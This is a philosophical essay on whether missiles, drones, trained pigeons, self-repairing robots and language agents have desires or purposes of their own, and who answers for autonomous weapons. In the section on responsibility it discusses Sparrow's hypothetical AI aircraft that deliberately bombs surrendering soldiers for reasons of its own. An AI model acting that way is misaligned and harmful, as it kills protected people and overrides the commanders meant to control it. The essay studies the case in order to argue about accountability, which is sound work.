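| What desire or caring consists in | Heat-seeking missile with a fixed rule | Planning drone | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being disposed to bring the outcome about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true (Stalnaker) | No definite desire, because it has no separate beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Using the outcome to drive reward-based learning (Schroeder) | No | No, unless reaching the outcome also reinforces what it did | Yes |
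| Being disposed to pleasure and displeasure | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |
| The outcome's appearing good (Stampe and Oddie) | No | Only if a high score counts as appearing good | Yes |
| A larger structure inside the system that directs it (McShea) | No, since the field is outside it | Perhaps | Yes, if his hypothesis about the brain is right |
| Caring: standing to gain or lose by the outcome (Frankfurt) | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, for some outcomes |

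Some of the differences between the rows come from facts about the machines. Engineers can find out whether a machine can use a stored position for several goals, and whether success changes what a drone does next time. Whether a machine feels anything is also a fact about the machine, but there is no agreed way to find out.

A follower of Stalnaker and a follower of Schroeder could both know exactly how a planning drone works and still disagree about whether it wants to reach the gate. They would make the same predictions about its route and its response to a new scoring rule, and both would expect it to learn nothing from its successes. No further test of the drone would settle their disagreement, because it is about what to call a desire.

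Schroeder would say the disagreement is more than verbal. If "desire" names whatever lies behind Nora's wanting tea, as "water" names whatever is in rivers, then brain research could show that one of them is mistaken. The mechanism might turn out to be a learning signal, as Schroeder thinks, or pleasure itself, as the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued from much the same evidence about dopamine. If research found no single mechanism, people would have to decide which features of desire they cared about most.

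The missile's case leaves much less room for such a decision. The missile has a definite desire to hit its target only if every disposition to bring about an outcome counts as a desire. By that standard, the woman with a stutter would want to stutter, because she is disposed to do it.

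## Serving someone's purpose and having one's own

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Wiener had helped to found. He objected mainly to the 1943 paper that called target-seeking torpedoes purposeful. He thought this claim confused "serving a purpose" with "having purpose". A torpedo can serve the navy that fires it without having a purpose of its own, just as a hammer serves a carpenter.

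### Jonas on the torpedo

Jonas first objected to the paper's definition of a goal as a kind of final condition. He argued that all motion ends somewhere, so if a goal is simply where motion ends, death is the goal of life.

This is a fair objection to that definition, but it doesn't apply to the accounts that replaced it. Sheep die whatever their starting point and by many routes, so their lives are plastic with respect to death. But their lives are not persistent, because if a vet cures a dying sheep, its body doesn't make compensating changes to bring about its death.

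Jonas then asked what in the torpedo does the pursuing. Its receiver responds to sound and its motor responds to a current, but no part of it pursues the ship. If anything does, it must be the torpedo as a whole. Carl Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, retells the thought experiment Jonas used against this idea. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is his instrument. If he is then replaced by a mechanism that connects the receiver to the rudder, that mechanism is only another part, with no more purpose than the rudder, and nothing explains why the torpedo as a whole should gain a purpose.

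The argument assumes that the mechanism has no purpose, which is what Jonas had to prove. Wiener and his colleagues held that a torpedo becomes purposeful when a mechanism does the pilot's job. Jonas denied this, but replacing the pilot with a mechanism gives no reason to side with him. Failing to find a part of the torpedo that pursues the ship wouldn't support him either, because no single cell in the pilot pursues the ship, yet the pilot has a purpose. Jonas could reply that the pilot is different because he is alive. He had a theory of why that matters, but his conclusion would then depend entirely on that theory.

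The thought experiment does support a weaker conclusion, that good steering doesn't show whose purpose is behind it. With the pilot aboard, the torpedo follows the ship well, and nobody supposes that it has a purpose of its own in addition to his. Jonas also assumed that the pilot wants to hit the ship, but a pilot could steer just as well for some other reason. During the Second World War, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide missiles by pecking at an image of the target for food.

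### The pigeon in the nose of the bomb

B. F. Skinner's *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) describes his attempt to guide bombs with live pigeons. In 1940 he harnessed a pigeon to a hoist so it could steer by moving its head. Assistants pushed the hoist across a room towards a bull's-eye with grain at its centre, and the bird learned to reach the grain from any starting position.

In the later design, a lens projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate in front of the pigeon, and the bird pecked at the image. Pecks in the centre of the plate left the course unchanged. If the image moved even a quarter of an inch off centre, the pecks let more air through the valves on one side, which sent a correction to the steering. The trainers occasionally released a few grains onto the plate as a reward, and gradually made the rewards rarer until a bird would track a target for minutes without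 any.

The birds learned to ignore patches that represented clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to keep to one target while another was in view. In one demonstration, a pigeon held a simulated missile on a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although it would have lost the target if it had paused for a second or two. Skinner's team put three pigeons in the nose of each missile and steered by majority vote. They also worked out a way to punish a bird that chose a different ship from the other two, and the bird would switch to their ship at once.

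By December 1943 a team of three pigeons could keep a simulator pointed at a target that moved around a room. The government's scientists were not convinced, and one calculated that the signal would make the missile swing wildly and lose its target, although another had watched the simulator perform well. Skinner then showed a committee a live pigeon, which pecked steadily at the image, stopped as soon as someone blocked the projector, and resumed within a fraction of a second when the image returned. The committee was amused, and the project lost its funding. MIT Technology Review reports that the military preferred the Bat, a bomb that found its target by radar and became the first fully automatic guided missile used in combat.

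Navy researchers later tested pigeons in simulators and found that a single bird tracked surprisingly well, though it sometimes lost the target. Skinner reports no test in which a pigeon steered a real bomb. The evidence shows that pigeons could produce a good steering signal in a laboratory, but not that they would have hit ships.

Skinner's project to guide missiles with pigeons shows how the bird's purpose differed from the weapon's. The pigeon pecked because pecking had brought it grain. It knew nothing about the war, and a hit would have killed it. After so much training, it may have been pecking out of habit rather than for grain, as heavily trained rats sometimes do when they press a lever. Birds that Skinner kept for six years without practice still struck the right target immediately, but he describes no experiment in which he made grain unappealing to a pigeon to see whether it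 would stop pecking.

| What steers the weapon | What the controller wants | What the steering tends towards | Whose purpose a hit serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's pilot | A hit | A hit | The pilot's and his navy's |
| Skinner's pigeon | Grain, unless it pecks from habit | A hit | The military's |
| The Bat's radar | Nothing, according to Jonas | A hit | The military's |

If a mechanism replaces Jonas's pilot, nothing aboard wants to hit the ship any more. The pigeon wanted grain, and replacing it with radar removes that desire without changing what the weapon is for. A weapon can therefore home on a ship without anything aboard wanting it to, which supports Jonas. But the pigeon had a purpose of its own while serving someone else's, so showing that a thing serves another's purpose doesn't show that it has none of its own.

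### Why a thing is there

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. On his account, the function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A missile has a seeker because seekers track heat, and it tracks heat because it has one. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. The same distinction offers an answer to Richard Taylor, who asked why a missile's goal should be to hit its target and not to make smoke. Air forces have missiles because missiles hit aircraft, and they would have them even if the explosions made no smoke.

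The definition counts some effects as functions when they are not. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose that carries poisonous gas, but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas because it is there, but releasing gas is not its function.

Wright treated behaviour in a similar way. An animal does something for the sake of a result if doing it tends to produce that result and the animal does it because it tends to produce that result. Skinner's pigeons seem to meet both conditions. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* argues that some behaviour learned through reward is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, though it suggests that the ordinary idea of a goal is closely tied to belief and desire.

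But Wright's formula appears to give the pigeon two goals. It pecks at the ship because doing so brought it grain, and also because doing so steers the bomb into the ship, which is why Skinner rewarded those pecks and not others. The two goals differ in their source, since the first explanation depends on what happened to the bird and the second on what Skinner wanted. The only such explanation for a simple missile's turns depends on what its engineers wanted.

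Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects with good reason that human action doesn't fit Wright's analysis. A man may take a worthless pill because he believes it will cure his cold. He can't be taking it because it tends to cure colds. Wright's account therefore seems better suited to functions and trained behaviour than to intentional action.

The missile that formed by chance from scrap metal tests what history contributes. It still homes in on targets, but its seeker has no function on Wright's account either, and nobody has given the missile a purpose. If a passing soldier found it and fitted it to an aircraft, it would acquire a borrowed purpose, and it would lose that purpose if he threw it away, all without any change inside the missile.

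Boorse described a similar accident in which the whole lion species comes into existence one day without having evolved. On a purely historical account, the lions' hearts would have no function, which many philosophers find hard to accept. It would be even harder to accept that the lions weren't hungry. They would soon start looking for food, whereas the accidental missile has only its steering until somebody finds a use for it. If that is right, having a purpose of one's own depends at least partly on one's present condition.

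### Purposes that come from elsewhere

Daniel Dennett argued that a creature's purpose can be its own even if it comes from outside the creature. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century, so he has his body frozen and builds a robot to protect it. For four hundred years the robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots competing for the same supplies. Its builder can't foresee all this, so he has to let it make plans for itself.

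A critic could say that the robot has no purposes of its own because they are all borrowed from the man in the freezer. Dennett replied that, by the same reasoning, people would have none either. Natural selection shaped their bodies and desires because these helped to pass on their genes.

The frozen man wants to survive, but genes and natural selection have no purposes, so human purposes aren't literally "borrowed" from them. Dennett's conclusion doesn't depend on this difference, though. Sheepdogs have an urge to herd because shepherds who wanted their flocks kept together bred them for it, and the urge is still the dogs' own.

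So a missile could have a purpose of its own even though engineers gave it its steering, but this doesn't show that it does. The robot that guards the frozen man can revise its plans and might eventually abandon him, while a simple missile has no plans to revise. Dennett's reply also leaves open what a sheepdog has that a shepherd's whistle lacks, though shepherds are responsible for both.

### Only living things have needs

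For Jonas, the difference was that an animal has needs. Its body constantly breaks down, and it has to keep acting to rebuild itself from what it takes in, or it stops existing. A machine exists whether or not it is running. A missile can lie in a crate for ten years and lose nothing by not flying, but a sheepdog shut in a crate with no food would die within weeks.

Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free in that it keeps its form while its material changes, and needful in that it must keep taking in new material. He thought this condition is why things matter to an animal, and that cybernetics had left it out by describing only signals and movements.

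He also thought that physics could never discover it. An observer who knew every physical law and the position of every particle would see matter passing through a region of space, but would have no special reason to treat that region as an individual. He thought people recognise life because they are alive themselves and know from their own experience what it is to need something.

Stated this simply, the criterion gives some wrong answers. A candle flame also has to keep going to exist, and its heat melts the wax that fuels it, but nobody thinks a flame has purposes. And some organisms can be at rest. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later when they get wet.

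### Parts that maintain each other

Some theoretical biologists and philosophers, including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, have tried to explain more exactly how an organism maintains itself. They start with constraints, which are structures that channel a process, as a pipe channels water. In an organism, the constraints depend on each other. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes from drifting away, and some of those enzymes make the material that renews the membrane.

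One can apply the theory by listing a system's parts and drawing an arrow from one part to another whenever the first helps to make, repair or preserve the second. A system has organisational closure if every part has at least one arrow leading in and one leading out, so that each depends on another part and supports another. If the number of parts is finite, some of the arrows must then form a loop. A system that is closed in this sense still has to take in energy and material from outside to keep the loop going.

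The feedback between a missile's seeker and its fins is also a loop, but a loop of signals. Neither part makes or repairs the other, and technicians do any repairs. A candle flame comes closer to maintaining itself, because it produces the heat that keeps it burning. But it doesn't make the wick or the wax, and it uses both up.

Sachs uses this theory to argue that Jonas was right about feedback but wrong to rule out every circular process. Feedback can't explain why organisms have purposes, because a signal can travel round a fixed structure forever without helping to maintain it, but Sachs thinks that closure does explain it. An organism is free because its mutually supporting parts protect it from many outside changes, and needful because it must draw on energy and material to preserve those parts. On this account, needful freedom is a form of organisation that biologists can recognise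 and study without relying on an inner experience of being alive.

Sachs also argues that natural selection can't take the place of closure. Selection can explain why lions have sharp teeth, but only because there were already lions that fed, grew and reproduced. He thinks selection requires organisms that already have goals, so it can't be why organisms have goals in the first place. If he is right, Dennett's comparison is weaker, since selection would have altered existing purposes and not supplied the first ones. A follower of Dennett could answer that the earliest self-copying molecules had no goals and that selection still worked on them.

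The theory has not shown that closure amounts to purpose. A cell will fall apart unless certain processes continue, and the theory's supporters call the continuation of those processes the cell's goal. But a hurricane will also end unless warm water continues to feed it, so supporters have to explain why more mutual dependence would make something act in order not to end. Sachs concedes that the theory may identify the kind of process on which purpose depends without showing how purpose arises from it.

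In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) moves the emphasis from how an organism maintains itself to how it lives, arguing that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life through many coordinated activities. A leaf-tailed gecko hides, hunts and reproduces, and these activities fit together over its lifetime. Nahas also reverses the usual comparison between organisms and machines. He argues that a part or tool has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so a machine's purpose can't explain what it is for an organism to have one. On this view, a missile's purpose makes sense only as part of what the people who fire it are doing.

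Other recent work draws the same line between organisms and machines but disagrees about its basis. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) follows Aristotle in holding that an oak's growth comes from its own nature, while makers and users impose a bed's function on it. An artefact's materials keep their own natures, however. The pigeon in Skinner's weapon, for example, remained a hungry animal after the engineers had built it into a bomb.

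*A Matter of Time* (2026) defends organisational closure and warns against calling every stable system an agent, because doing so hides the difference between systems that generate their own standards and systems whose goals come from a designer or observer. It says that people don't yet know how to build a machine with this kind of organisation, but it doesn't claim that metal or silicon could never have it.

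Some biologists reject the whole approach. Why Evolution Is True's *a new paper attacking the idea of purpose agency and goals* (2025) calls the concept of agency and purpose in biology "misguided" and criticises a foundation that spent $14.5 million studying it. The post mainly disputes the idea that organisms guide their own development and evolution towards goals. One can reject that idea and still think that a hungry pigeon is trying to find grain.

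### The honeybee and the robot

When a worker honeybee stings a person, her barbed sting usually stays in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen, and she soon dies. Like the missile, she is destroyed by a successful attack, which is a problem for the view that an organism's purposes all come from its need to survive.

One response is to count the colony as the organism. Workers rarely reproduce, and a sting that drives off a bear helps maintain the hive. This explains what stinging is for, but if the purpose belongs only to the colony, the bee is serving it, which makes the bee look more like a missile that the hive launches.

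It is more plausible that having needs makes a thing capable of having purposes of its own, but that not all of those purposes must serve its needs. The bee has spent weeks feeding herself and avoiding danger, so she can have purposes of her own, and defending the hive can be one of them. People also die for causes. Nahas's account can allow for such purposes, because defending the hive is part of a worker bee's way of life even when it kills her. But this response gives up the simplest version of Jonas's argument. If a bee's purposes needn't serve her own survival, a missile's destruction at the end of its flight doesn't show that the missile has no purpose of its own.

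Robots that look after themselves raise the opposite problem. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. They normally turned away from very bright light, but when their batteries ran low, they followed a bright lamp into a hutch and recharged. A drone that flies home when its battery is low does something similar.

These machines regulate their own condition, but they don't need electricity the way a bee needs nectar. A tortoise with a flat battery can start again next year, but a starved bee can't, because the processes that kept her body intact have stopped. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building more vulnerable robots out of soft materials, with sensors that register damage throughout the body. Such a robot would have more to regulate, but it would still lack closure unless it also rebuilt the parts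 that did the regulating.

Now imagine a robot whose joints and circuits wear out within days. It survives by collecting scrap and using each of its parts to remake others. If it stops for an hour, it decays beyond repair.

| | Would stopping end it? | Do its parts make and repair each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile | No | No |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
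| Dried tardigrade | It has almost stopped already | Only once it revives |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that rebuilds itself | Yes | Yes |

By the standard of closure, the robot has needs in the same sense as the bee. Someone who denies this because the robot is made of metal has dropped that standard and is judging by material instead. Jonas might still object that the robot has no inner experience of need, but that objection makes experience the criterion, so the robot's organisation doesn't settle whether it has needs.

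The criterion therefore comes closest to identifying life, or something organised as living things are. It also identifies one kind of purpose, which belongs to things with a standard of doing well that nobody assigned to them. Water is good for an oak, for example, whether or not anyone wants the oak to grow. A missile's engineers and users decide what counts as its doing well, and they could change that standard, even to one unrelated to hitting targets.

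Closure can give a system something to lose, but needing something is not enough for caring about it in the ordinary sense. If it were, an oak would care about rain. Most people would say that the rain also has to matter from the oak's point of view, and closure doesn't show that the oak has one.

Wanting doesn't require need, either. Suppose that Nora, the tea drinker, became indestructible overnight and no longer had to eat, drink or sleep. She might still want a cup of tea and would probably still care about her friends. She would have these desires now even if she could have developed them only because she once had needs. A missile that has lain undamaged in its crate for ten years has no needs in Jonas's sense, but that alone doesn't prove that it has no desires.

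## What a machine's goals would mean for harm and responsibility

When a missile follows a flare, the pilot escapes and an air force loses an expensive weapon. Whether anything bad has happened to the missile is another matter. Here is an argument that it has:

1. Things go well for something to the extent that it gets what it wants, and badly to the extent that it doesn't.
2. The missile wants to hit the aircraft.
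3. The flare stops the missile from hitting the aircraft.
4. So the flare is bad for the missile.

The first premise is a popular theory of welfare, meaning how well or badly things go for someone. People who think only feeling beings have welfare reject it, at least for things that feel nothing. Those who accept it for machines as well as people can still reject the second premise for a machine as simple as a missile. Even if the missile wants something, it may not want the aircraft. If it wants the hottest source in view, the flare satisfies that want, and the pilot who released it has benefited the missile.

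The American philosopher John Basl argues, without relying on desires, that if plants have a good of their own because natural selection gave their parts functions, then artefacts have one too, because designers chose their parts for what they do. On this view, following a flare could be bad for a missile as drought is bad for a tree. But Basl denies that an artefact's good matters morally, so nobody has a duty to mend a can opener for its own sake. He concludes that a plant's good doesn't matter morally either.

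### Why feeling might be necessary

Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, holds that nothing can have interests unless it can suffer or enjoy things. Joseph Moore, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, calls this claim the weakest part of Singer's argument. Singer's example is a boy who kicks a stone along a road, which isn't against the stone's interests because it has none. The claim does need more support than this, because a stone has neither feelings nor desires, so the example doesn't show which of them interests require.

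A better argument starts from the idea that something can be good for a person only if it stirs their feelings. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes Stan, a city lawyer who sincerely believes that life in a small town would be best for him, but who becomes glum and struggles to get out of bed whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong. If that is right, nothing can be good for a being that has no feelings, so a missile would be no better off for hitting an aircraft than for hitting a flare.

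In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that what is good for someone must appeal to them in some way, but they argue that a being with desires could meet this condition without being conscious. They also point out that people's lives can improve while they are unconscious. Suppose Nora wants a friend to recover from an illness, and the friend recovers while Nora is in a dreamless sleep. Her life seems to have gone better, although she felt nothing at the time.

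Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that satisfied desires benefit only someone who is capable of feeling. Nora has that capacity even when she is asleep. This seems the right answer to the sleeping case, which shows that someone can benefit without feeling it at the time, but not that something that never feels anything can benefit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being that behaves just like a human but has no experiences. If satisfying its desires didn't already benefit it, they argue, adding a constant experience of a plain white field or a constant mild pleasure wouldn't change that. So they doubt that a being needs consciousness to benefit from getting what it wants. Veit answers that these experiences are unrelated to what the being wants. If it felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted, he thinks, we would judge that getting it made its life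 better.

Veit's version explains why adding the white field seems pointless, but it doesn't prove that feeling is necessary. Someone who thinks the being benefited from its satisfied desires all along can say the new feelings merely add a second benefit.

### Desire and agency without feeling

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, programs that use a language model to record observations and make plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and changed its plans to suit them. The agent stored its goals and observations as sentences and used both to decide what to do next. According to many theories of belief and desire, it would therefore have both.

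A desire may also have to be more than a disposition to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's view that getting what one wants is good for a person only if it genuinely attracts her. They suggest that a machine might count as attracted to an action if it reached that action by reasoning towards its basic goals, which would exclude compulsions and rote habits. A simple missile doesn't reason towards anything, so it fails this test. The planning drone, which scores the predicted results of its commands, comes closer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place self-driving cars much further from adult humans than language agents are, and accept that theories may disagree about whether such cars want anything. (*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading theories of welfare don't support their conclusion even for current language agents.)

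They also hold that something has beliefs and desires only if its movements aren't explained by someone else's thoughts about each one. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but it has no beliefs or desires, because the puppeteer's thoughts explain each movement. A remotely piloted drone fails this condition whenever its pilot steers it. A homing missile arguably meets it, since nobody is thinking about its particular turns as it makes them. Meeting the condition would show that the missile isn't a puppet, but not that it wants anything.

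Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), argues that agency can be enough to make a being count morally for its own sake. He borrows a case from the philosopher Lori Gruen in which a person kidnapped by aliens pleads with them to let her go. She might mention that captivity will make her lonely and depressed, but most of her plea would be about her plans, her friends and her wish to run her own life. Kagan thinks this shows how much agency matters. Because the prisoner can also feel, her case doesn't show that agency would matter without feeling, so Kagan turns to HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks switching HAL off forever would wrong it even if it felt nothing.

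Delon similarly argues in *Agential value* that planning, exploring and playing can be good for an agent that has no feelings. He discusses David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", who are conscious and have projects but never feel pleasure or distress. It seems wrong to kill or imprison them. But because they are conscious, the example is better support for the claim that a being can matter without pleasure and pain than for the claim that it can matter without any experience.

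*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) reports that Kagan defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them. His account of desire is close to Stalnaker's, which the planning drone meets and the simple missile doesn't. Kagan's definition therefore excludes the missile but seems to include the drone, unless he adds a further condition.

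Behaviour alone, however complex, may not be enough to give a machine moral status. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) imagines a robot with a chip that lists how a certain person, say Nora, would respond to every possible input. If a boulder were about to crush either Nora or the robot, almost everyone would save Nora without hesitation. Köhler thinks this is because we don't believe the robot has a mind, and our judgments about what matters morally tend to follow our judgments about what has a mind. If he is right, we can't conclude that a missile matters morally just because its behaviour tends towards a hit.

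### Thermostats and very small weights

Brouwer and van der Deijl object that Kagan's definition is too broad. They think it implies, absurdly, that a thermostat would count morally if McCarthy and Dennett were right to credit it with beliefs and desires. Kagan has told them that he could require more complex representations and more varied responses, which HAL would have and a thermostat wouldn't. They doubt that anyone can find a level of complexity at which a machine suddenly begins to matter morally.

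Kagan imagines robots from another planet that express deep concern for their offspring but feel nothing, and he thinks this is a reason to count them morally. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask whether anyone moved by the robots' pleas has been fooled by their behaviour. They think that caring, in the sense that matters morally, involves an experience of caring.

One can also avoid drawing a line by treating moral weight as a matter of degree. Tomasik, in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, argues that video-game characters differ from animals in degree and not in kind. Some track their own health and act to protect it. In one game, drones use a formula that includes each building's damage to choose which one to attack. Tomasik thinks that apparently goal-directed behaviour and a measure of how well one is doing may each matter a little. He compares human sentience to a boulder, and that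 of a present-day game character to perhaps a grain of sand. A missile has goal-directed behaviour, and one could read its steering error as a crude measure of how well it is doing, so on this view it might have some tiny moral weight too.

This would make no practical difference to the pilot. If frustrating a missile were a billionth as bad as killing a person, she would have to lure away a billion missiles to do as much harm as one death. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini urge great caution about harming machines that might have welfare, but they allow such harm when the benefit makes up for it, as saving a pilot's life easily does.

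Small moral weights are a bigger problem when many machines have them. Suppose that a power cut stops a billion thermostats from keeping their rooms warm, and that each thermostat's failure counts a billionth as much as one cold person. Together the failures count as much as one additional cold person. If each counts a millionth as much, they count as much as a thousand. It is hard to see what evidence would favour one figure over the other. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016) record that Tomasik gives even a single electron a very small moral weight, without estimating a figure, and thinks that the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe might matter together.

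Treating moral weight as a matter of degree makes it less absurd to say that a thermostat matters, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's weight is above zero. If welfare requires feeling and thermostats feel nothing, even a billion of them have no welfare. Tomasik would reject this reasoning because he thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that very simple systems may have a trace of it.

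### Who answers for a strike

Suppose a heat-seeking missile hits an airliner. Its flight was goal-directed, but nobody would hold the missile responsible. An agent is responsible for an act only if it can understand what it is doing and recognise reasons against it. The missile can't detect that there are people in the aircraft, let alone treat this as a reason to turn away. Wanting to hit the aircraft wouldn't make the missile responsible either. A sheepdog that chases a flock over a cliff may have badly wanted to chase it, but the farmer is responsible for the loss.

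With the missile, there are people to ask. The pilot may have fired without checking what the aircraft was, or the engineers may have known about a fault and hidden it. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with more autonomous weapons there might be nobody. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons of its own, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility:

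- **The designers.** They may have warned the military that the machine could attack the wrong people. And the more the machine decides for itself, the less its designers can control or predict what it does.
- **The commander.** She ordered the mission, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame her for a choice she didn't make.
- **The machine.** Sparrow thinks that holding it responsible makes sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer.

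He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. The third step depends on the same issue as the flare. If nothing can be bad for a machine, then scrapping it does not punish it.

One reply is that a commander can be responsible for a risk even if she can't predict which strikes will hit the wrong target. Suppose tests show that a loitering drone's software picks the wrong object in 2 per cent of attacks. A commander who orders a hundred attacks should expect about two mistakes. She knowingly imposes that risk on the people in the area, and she can be asked whether the mission justified it. If nobody tested the software, she has to answer for sending the drones without knowing the risk.

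This reply works well for existing weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance, but less well for Sparrow's aircraft, which has its own reasons and might act in ways that no test revealed. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. A commander who sends child soldiers into battle is surely to blame for doing so. But blaming her for that decision may not amount to holding her responsible for each thing they then do, and Sparrow was worried about this gap.

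### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think something would be wrong with autonomous weapons even if they never attacked the wrong target. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they consider a soldier who enlists because he hates people of a certain race and wants to kill them. He obeys every order and every law of war, so his actions might look just like a good soldier's. It still seems wrong to send him to war, because he kills for a terrible reason.

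A machine wouldn't kill out of hatred, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it couldn't kill for a good reason either. Acting for a reason requires a suitable belief and desire on one theory, and the ability to regard a fact as counting in favour of an act on another. They think machines have neither, so a machine's decision to kill would be morally deficient in at least one respect, however accurate it was. A planning drone may meet the first condition, but nothing in its model or scoring rule represents a person's death as needing justification.

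The obvious reply is that the relevant reasons are those of the people who use the weapon. Bullets have no reasons, and that is not an objection to using them. The racist soldier is objectionable because he kills out of hatred, but a missile has no attitudes. A pilot who fires at an aircraft attacking a town has a good reason to destroy that aircraft, so the missile doesn't need a reason of its own.

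The pilot's reason still applies when the strike happens because she picked out the aircraft only seconds earlier. A loitering drone may circle for hours before it attacks. Suppose a commander has good reason to destroy any tank in a certain valley and sends a drone to do it. Two hours later, a crew climbs out of its tank and raises a white flag. The commander's reason no longer applies to that tank, but if the drone recognises only tanks, it attacks anyway. A human soldier could have seen the flag and held fire. To avoid such a strike, the commander has to limit how long and how widely the drone searches, or keep someone watching who can call it off.
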